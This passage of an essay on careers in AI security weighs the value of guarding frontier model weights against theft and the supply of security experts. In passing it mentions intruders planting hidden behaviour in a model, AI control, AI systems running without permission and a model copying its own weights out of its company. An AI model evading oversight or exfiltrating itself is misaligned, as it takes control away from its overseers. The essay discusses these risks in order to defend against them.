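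So he was right about the method's importance and how soon China would have it, but the record does not support his account of how China would get it. The method may still have leaked secretly, and a forecast of undetected theft is almost impossible to refute. R1 is stronger evidence against his expectation that American companies would be years ahead if they kept their secrets.

### Karnofsky's case

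In the 80,000 Hours compilation, Holden Karnofsky says he had imagined many ways the arrival of powerful AI could go well, and almost all of them required that no evil person steal the weights. This holds whether the main danger is misuse, a misaligned model or something more exotic, so people who disagree about which risk is largest all have reason to value security. His argument does not depend on a national race or a forecast.

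Karnofsky listed security as one of four ways to improve the odds, alongside alignment research, a careful AI company, and standards with monitoring. These can support one another. For example, a monitoring regime could include severe penalties for a state caught stealing a model. If governments ever license the training of frontier models, he would require a minimum level of security for a licence.

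He also wanted "people with good values" to control more of the powerful systems and use them to enforce law and order. This part of the argument is much less neutral, because people who doubt the values of the companies or their governments have less reason to want the companies' models protected.

### If open models catch up within months

Many people think the secrets will not stay valuable long enough to be worth guarding. In an internal memo that leaked in May 2023, Google engineer Luke Sernau wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage, because volunteers building on LLaMA were already solving problems the companies considered unsolved. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Aschenbrenner had expected this gap to widen as the leading companies stopped publishing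 their methods.

A short gap lowers the value of security but doesn't eliminate it. As Karnofsky argued, a delay of even a few months can mean that a thief arrives too late. Software companies can also use the time to fix flaws that a new model can find. The three months are counted from a model's release, but a thief could steal it earlier. A thief with lasting access could steal each new model as it appeared and never fall behind.

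This reply is weakest for dangers that a delay only postpones. If an open model will help terrorists build a weapon next spring, preventing a theft this winter gives people only a few more months to prepare. Someone who worries mainly about such misuse should care at least as much about which weights developers publish as about theft.

### Routes around the vault

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that keeping technology closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. R1 supports his view, whether its developers found the method independently or had help from OpenAI's outputs. Thiergart addressed why security should still matter if China is catching up in her 2025 talk.

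Theft avoids the limits of distillation and independent discovery. A rival can distil only a model it can query, which rules out models the developer keeps for internal use, and independent discovery takes researchers, computing power and luck. Security is therefore most valuable for models not yet on sale, above all the automated researcher that worries Aschenbrenner. It matters less for a model that has been on sale for half a year, because rivals have had plenty of time to learn from it without stealing it.

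Security also protects against sabotage. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that sabotage alone could cause a catastrophe. An intruder who can alter a model's training might plant hidden behaviour in it, and the danger would be the same even if rivals had equally good models.

### Can spying calm a race?

During the Cold War, American politicians feared that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed it had very few. The historian John Lewis Gaddis has argued that such reconnaissance helped keep the peace because each side could see what the other was doing. An AI developer that knew its rivals were far behind might likewise spend more time on safety, but it could not know this if their security were perfect.

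Spying would also reveal when rivals are close. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of such a race, in which each team can skimp on safety to finish sooner. In the model, the danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win, but teams that know they are level have a strong reason to cut corners. The model is simplified and does not settle what real governments would do, but it undermines the assumption that knowing more about rivals generally calms a race.

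Unlike satellite photography, AI espionage also spreads technical knowledge. A spy who reads a rival's research messages to check its progress also learns how it made that progress, while a photograph of a missile does not help anyone build it. Inspections or the cryptographic proofs that Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped for could reassure rivals while spreading less of this knowledge, if anyone makes them work.

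### Secrecy and power

In the same 80,000 Hours compilation, Rob Wiblin guessed that most people would think strict security for frontier models good or at worst neutral, and the policy researcher Tantum Collins agreed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is an exception. In a July 2024 letter defending open models, he argued that America's adversaries are good at espionage, so closed models would probably leave them and a few big companies with the best AI while universities and small firms went without.

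Secrecy can also hide dangers. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies hold important information about the risks of their systems, have little obligation to share it, and use confidentiality agreements that stop staff from raising concerns. Stricter security could give employers another reason to silence staff. Aschenbrenner, who disagrees, quotes the physicist Niels Bohr insisting in 1939 that secrecy must never enter physics.

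The two aims conflict less over weights than over algorithmic secrets. A company can guard its weights closely and still publish its safety tests, admit outside auditors and protect employees who report problems, because none of these requires sharing the weights. Guarding algorithmic secrets is harder to reconcile with openness, because an auditor may have to understand a training method to judge whether it is safe. Aschenbrenner's full programme goes much further, with security clearances, constant monitoring of staff and limits on their freedom to leave. He thought only something close to a government project could bring the chance of a successful Chinese theft below 10%. Such a project would give a few people control of a very powerful technology, and the security measures themselves would not restrain how they used it.

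### How much lead, and for what?

The time that security protects is the extra time a rival would need to catch up without theft, minus the time the developer loses to security measures. Suppose a rival needs eight months on its own but only two with stolen weights. Preventing the theft protects six months, but a 10% slowdown over the eight months loses the developer a little under one, which leaves about five. If the rival would need only three months on its own, the same calculation leaves less than one. These figures are only illustrations, but the length of the lead explains much of the disagreement, since Aschenbrenner assumed a lead of years and his critics assume one of months.

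*Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that security good enough to stop states would greatly slow safety research as well as capabilities research. A developer might still gain more than it lost if it spent the months when its models were protected from theft testing them and improving their safety. If it used that time only to train a stronger model, it would have kept the old model from thieves for longer, but the extra time would not have made the new one safer.

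Aschenbrenner mostly treats the United States as a single competitor, although its companies also race one another. A company six months ahead of China but only one month ahead of an American rival can hardly spend six months on safety, because the rival would overtake it first. Unless the leading companies agree to slow down together or a government makes them, each company's lead over its nearest competitor limits how long it can spend on safety, and protection against foreign thieves does little to extend that lead.

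## Are security experts still the bottleneck, and who should take this path?

However valuable preventing theft is, one more security worker adds little if an equally good one would have taken the post anyway. In 2019 there was direct evidence that good candidates were hard to find. Open Philanthropy had started looking in February 2018 for a full-time security expert to advise the organisations it funded. It had still hired nobody when Zabel and Muehlhauser's *Information security careers for GCR reduction* described the search more than a year later.

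Senior professionals kept telling Zabel and Muehlhauser that it was a "seller's market". A strong candidate could earn a six- or seven-figure sum leading a large team at a well-known technology company, whereas the Open Philanthropy job was unusual and would bring little prestige. Open Philanthropy also knew too little about security to judge candidates well, was wary of showing a newcomer its grantees' weak points, and feared that grantees would feel obliged to work with whomever it hired. A larger supply of experts would not have removed these last three obstacles, though Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that experts who shared their concerns would find the job more attractive and could help judge other candidates.

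### What the 2019 forecast counted

Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that there was demand for 3 to 15 security experts in work on catastrophic risks, mostly in AI. They thought demand would probably exceed 25 within ten years and could plausibly exceed 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them intensified.

These numbers soon looked small compared with company hiring. Ladish recalled in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that he and one colleague, both part-time, were Anthropic's whole security team in early 2022. By February 2024 the team had a few dozen people and was due to double. The 80,000 Hours job board listed 91 security jobs in March 2025, about one in nine of its listings.

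The latest hiring counts cover only one speciality, catching insiders. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, cites figures from the data company Revelio Labs. Anthropic was recruiting for 33 such posts in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024, and OpenAI's number rose from 9 to 22 in a year. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, yet a former US Secret Service agent says in the article that the two companies still can't fill them.

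Engineers earn similar sums. Anthropic's job advert *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) offers $405,000 to $485,000 for work that includes protecting model weights. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Agent Security* offers $266,000 to $445,000 plus shares. High pay is some evidence of scarcity, but AI companies pay other engineers very well too. Long-running adverts are weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2025) first appeared in January 2025 and was still up in August 2026, but Anthropic may be using it for a series of hires.

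Zabel and Muehlhauser's forecast covered only posts that focus on catastrophic risk, not whole company security departments. Their own vacancy was one such post, and it involved several organisations with different needs and unusual enemies. A company's security staff also have to protect customer data, manage passwords and check the third-party code its engineers use. Many posts mix the two kinds of work. For instance, OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* covers data centres, networks and user data as well as access to model weights.

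Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, has made an estimate that is easier to compare with the forecast. Chaver, in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, picked out five neglected problems:

- keeping thieves away from models and training methods
- controlling who can use a model's dangerous abilities
- verifying how others use their computing power
- getting useful work from AI systems that nobody fully trusts
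- preventing and detecting AI systems that run without permission

Chaver estimated that about 120 people had done significant work on these problems with catastrophic risk in mind, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full-time. The full-time equivalent is already above the lower forecast for 2029, but only the full headcount is above the higher one. Chaver calls the investigation relatively shallow, and the estimate doesn't include unfilled jobs. Even so, the field has clearly grown several times over and is still small enough for one experienced person to matter.

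### How the standard advice changed

80,000 Hours has done more than any other organisation to turn the 2019 argument into career advice. In 2023 it published a review of the career by Jarrah Bloomfield, and that April it added information security to its list of priority paths. *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* reported that AI companies often called these roles very important but hard to fill. It also described the personal risk as low, because someone who never found a high-impact post would still have skills that other employers wanted.

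By 2026 the review had a new title, 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, and much of the advice was different.

| | Bloomfield, 2023 | 80,000 Hours, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What to protect | AI companies, biosecurity researchers, grant-makers, governments | AI systems, and the means of checking and governing them |
| Roles | Mostly defensive: security analyst, security engineer, IT security officer | Research, engineering, founding companies, policy advice, building up the field |
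| Employers | A technology, finance or security firm to learn in, then any organisation with an important mission | Frontier AI companies, government AI institutes in the US and UK, think tanks such as RAND, security start-ups |
| Way in | A degree or a junior IT job, then a few years of learning from experienced colleagues | Apply at once if experienced; otherwise a fellowship or one narrow speciality |
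| Main caution | "Security theatre" | Little feedback, and work that may soon be out of date or never see use |

80,000 Hours now recommends this path to people who have security experience or can gain it quickly, while an earlier 2026 version of its advice recommended it to anyone well suited to it. Its reasoning is that security professionals can learn the necessary AI background on the job, whereas AI specialists would need far longer to learn security. The scope now includes AI control, the design of safeguards that hold even if the AI system tries to get around them.

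Security theatre is work that satisfies an auditor without making anything much safer. Bloomfield warned that many organisations have security teams mainly to comply with regulations, and that professionals often realise they are achieving very little. The 2026 review drops this warning, perhaps because it steers readers towards employers that face serious attackers. Newcomers still need the warning because many will train at other organisations.

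*Information security become a hacker not a consultant*, a post by someone who had spent a year as a junior at a large consulting company, describes consultants who asked whether a client had a certain program and, if not, reported that the system was highly insecure. Others scored the client's defences from 1 to 5 by feel and then did elaborate arithmetic with the scores. The post draws on only five projects at one company, but readers who had built security products or paid for such advice recognised the description.

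### Would an ordinary professional do as well?

Bloomfield argued that someone who understands an organisation's cause can do much more for its security than a hire who doesn't, because standard security advice aims at profit and compliance. A reader found this surprising and wondered why an AI safety organisation couldn't hire ordinary professionals and explain its concerns to them.

A reply gave two examples of how that goes wrong. One company with altruistic goals hired contractors to protect its mission and explained its motives clearly, but the contractors wrote the kind of policies that reassure business customers, including a warning to staff not to be the reason the company "loses a sale". In the other case, when asked about the harm a stolen AI model could do to the world, the security chief of a large technology company recommended that AI companies buy insurance. The chief accepted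 that insurance would not help the victims, but was not used to thinking about harm beyond the company.

The reader instead concluded that if the experts are competent and only miss the point, a small specialist consultancy could teach organisations how to choose and brief them, and few people would need to learn security to reduce catastrophic risk. Another commenter liked the idea but wanted to try it with one or two organisations first, and thought each still needed someone on staff who was personally responsible for security. Open Philanthropy tried a few consultants and they did not meet its needs, which also counts against relying on them. But a consultancy could work well for small nonprofits that can't keep a senior expert busy all year.

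The largest AI companies can now hire much of the security expertise they lacked. The Stack reported that Anthropic had hired Netflix's former security chief to run its security, with the previous chief staying on as deputy. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and that both companies have recruited from US intelligence. Zabel and Muehlhauser had expected recruits with a prior interest in catastrophic risk to focus more on state attackers. Former counter-intelligence officers probably don't need that interest to take foreign spies seriously, so this advantage has shrunk at the companies where most of the jobs are. It may remain for less familiar dangers, such as a model that copies its own weights out of the company.

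Money doesn't solve every hiring problem, because hiring a spy as a security engineer is worse than leaving the job unfilled. According to Constantin, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more such applicants. Hiring also doesn't help much if managers reject the new staff's proposals because they could slow model development, a drawback Mehta also notes. In that case, the company's willingness to slow down limits its security as much as the supply of engineers does.

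### The same hire with different replacements

How much a person reduces risk by taking a security job depends a lot on who would have filled it otherwise. Suppose an AI company has a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen this year, and an engineer called Maya would reduce that to 9%.

- If the company would otherwise have hired Tom, who would have reduced the chance to 9.1%, Maya's counterfactual impact is a tenth of a percentage point.
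- If the post would have stayed empty all year, her impact is a full point, ten times as much.
- If the company would have hired someone who spent the year on compliance paperwork and left the chance at 10%, her impact is again a full point.

Maya's impact also depends on what Tom does next. If he goes to work for a bank, the first figure still holds. But suppose he joins a second AI company, which faces the same risk and would otherwise have found nobody. With Maya in the field, risk falls by 1 point at the first company and 0.9 points at the second, a total of 1.9. Without her, Tom goes to the first company, the second post stays empty, and the total is 0.9. Maya has then added a full point, even though the company that hired her had a nearly equal candidate.

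So the shortage across the whole field matters more than the list of applicants for one post. A candidate can't observe either well, but can ask how long a post has been open and how the employer would manage if they didn't join. The calculation also leaves out what Maya would have done instead. If she is already protecting a hospital or a power grid, the loss of her work there offsets some of the benefit of moving.

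### Which experts are scarce?

Chaver thinks the main shortage is of mid-career security engineers from AI companies, large cloud providers or national security, along with people with deep knowledge of AI hardware and infrastructure. 80,000 Hours agrees that the field has far more junior than senior people. Job adverts also favour experienced candidates. Anthropic asks for at least eight years of software engineering experience for its staff-level post. Huxiu reports that OpenAI asked for three years' experience for an internal risk investigator in early 2024, and now asks for eight years and a US security clearance for its senior investigator post.

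A graduate who starts a first engineering job in 2027 will have eight years of experience in 2035. Ordinary career progression is too slow for someone who expects the most dangerous period to come before then, and a research fellowship or a narrow speciality is more likely to let them contribute in time. Someone who is unsure about the timing can still start now, since the skills have other uses.

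Too many people may also retrain as security specialists. *We need non cybersecurity people too*, a post by a security mentor, says the mentor used to reassure IT workers that they didn't need to become machine learning researchers, and later had to tell them that they didn't need to become security specialists either. It argues that an organisation with an IT team and one security specialist is probably safer than one with a security team and no other technologists, because robust systems are easier to secure. An engineer who builds an AI company's cloud systems well may therefore do as much to prevent theft as another security specialist would.

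AI tools make the outlook for juniors less certain. In August 2025 The Information reported that a large IT company had cut half of its incident response team, which deals with break-ins, after automating "grunt work". Anthropic is rebuilding its management of security risks around automation, according to one of its adverts, and expects its internal risk investigators to use Claude. 80,000 Hours notes that the Firefox team fixed more security bugs in its first month with Anthropic's Mythos model than in the previous year.

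One company's cuts don't establish a trend, and the AI companies that know these tools best are still hiring. But routine monitoring and analysis, the jobs Bloomfield recommended to beginners in 2023, look easier to automate than deciding which attackers to prepare for or persuading researchers to accept a slower system. If companies automate the junior work, they may train fewer of the senior people they say they lack.

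### Does guarding an AI company help it race?

Bloomfield considered security a fairly safe choice for people who worry about doing harm. When hackers break into a company, much of the damage falls on outsiders who trusted it with their data, so preventing the break-in is good even if the company itself is not. This argument is weaker for model weights than for customer records, because critics of the company consider the weights themselves dangerous.

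Security work can also help a company grow. The contractors who wrote policies to win sales had misunderstood their client, but they were right that visible security reassures customers, and an AI company can spend the extra revenue on larger models. However, a developer that need not fear theft also gains time for safety checks, so whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends on what the company's leaders do with a secure lead. Chaver adds that better security could tempt a rival state to strike first because it can no longer steal.

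People who think the leading companies should not be building these systems at all have little reason to join one, but they can use the same skills elsewhere. Governments need people who can test models, and a treaty to limit AI would need experts in verification. 80,000 Hours lists verification, hardware security and infrastructure security among the areas with the most acute shortages.

### Who fits, and where to start

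The best candidates already work in security and have defended something that capable attackers wanted. Experience in national security, hardware, cryptography or managing junior staff makes them even more useful. Being able to work in the US or UK and qualify for a security clearance helps too. Zabel and Muehlhauser also looked for discretion and comfort with confidential work over long periods. Communication matters more than outsiders tend to expect, because the job involves asking colleagues to accept extra steps, and they will work around rules that seem pointless.

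The path suits some people less well. Someone who dislikes tinkering with computers will probably not enjoy the training, even for a good cause. Someone who needs close supervision may struggle in a small AI safety organisation where nobody else knows security. Zabel and Muehlhauser advised people to switch only if they could accept not finding a directly relevant job within a couple of years. They expected the training to be very challenging, but one of them thought the minimum talent needed was closer to managing school mathematics than to exceptional ability.

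Experienced professionals can apply for jobs now. For those who want to look around first, the earlier 2026 review from 80,000 Hours suggests attending the AI Security Forum, joining a week-long AI security bootcamp or talking to Heron, which advises security professionals on moving into AI. Coefficient Giving offers funding for career changes.

A software engineer can often try security work without quitting their job. One reader of the 2019 post, for example, applied for a six-month internal rotation as a security engineer at Google. A student can set up a web server at home, secure it and then try to break in, which costs almost nothing and quickly shows whether the work appeals to them. Bloomfield thought certificates could help someone without a degree get a first job, while the former consultant found that colleagues who held them were often unimpressive. A certificate is worth paying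 for only if the employers a person is aiming at ask for it.

In a first job, good colleagues matter more than the employer's mission, since small organisations rarely have time to train anyone. Applicants can find out whether a team does real security work by asking when it last delayed a product or changed an executive's mind.
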